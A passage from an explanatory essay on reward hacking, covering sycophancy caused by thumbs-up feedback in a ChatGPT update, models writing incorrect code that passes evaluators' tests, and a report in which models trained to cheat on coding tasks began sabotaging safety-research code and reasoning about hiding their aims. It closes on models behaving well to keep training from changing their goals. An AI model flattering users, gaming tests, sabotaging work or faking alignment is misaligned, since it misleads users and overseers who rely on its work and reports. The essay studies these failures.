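The primary reward is still higher for honesty in both cases. But once the thumbs reward counts for more than about 38% of the total, flattery earns more overall, so training will favor it.

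*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's automatic evaluations before the update's launch missed the problem, and that testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company launched the update because users had responded well in A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of people.

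Those A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in their own evaluation.

The mechanism here is similar to the one in 2018. The Atari labelers liked seeing the ball hit and ChatGPT's users liked reading flattery, so more feedback of the same kind would have strengthened the wrong goal in both cases. But the Atari contractors worked from instructions and had no stake in the answer, while ChatGPT users rate responses about their own work or problems. That probably makes the bias toward flattery stronger and harder to remove by writing better instructions.

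The account of the causes comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of other changes in the same update. But it fits what happened, and the company had little reason to invent a mistake in its own training.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking in programming tasks often looks like the failures of 2017, but the fault usually lies in a weak check, as it did for the racing boat, rather than in a learned reward. If a model can earn its reward by passing two easy tests, it gets nothing more for making the rest of the program work.

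In a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model's incorrect programs after training could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen them. Before training, its incorrect programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. In one pair of examples, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator identified only the original model's program as incorrect. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests even more.

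These failures can occur even when the model doesn't understand that it is being tested. In 2022 Gao and colleagues treated deliberate manipulation of the reward as a separate category. They didn't expect to see it in their experiments because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable enough.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests can change how a language model behaves in other situations. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to sabotage code meant for safety research and to reason about hiding its real aims, although the training had rewarded neither. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most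 of the other bad behavior disappeared. The researchers had supplied the cheats, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behavior, but not how often it does.

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 could not have shown anything like this. The agent that turned away from spiders in Hero had learned only one game, so a habit of cheating had no other tasks to spread to. A language model is trained on text about cheating, dishonesty and sabotage before its reinforcement learning begins. The effect of the instructions suggests that what the model learns from a cheat depends partly on whether the cheat counts as misconduct.

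Reasoning about training is also new. A model that behaves well to keep training from changing its aims must have some idea that it is being trained and what the training rewards. The Atari policies received four frames of a game at a time, with the score covered, and those images contained nothing about labelers, rewards or training.
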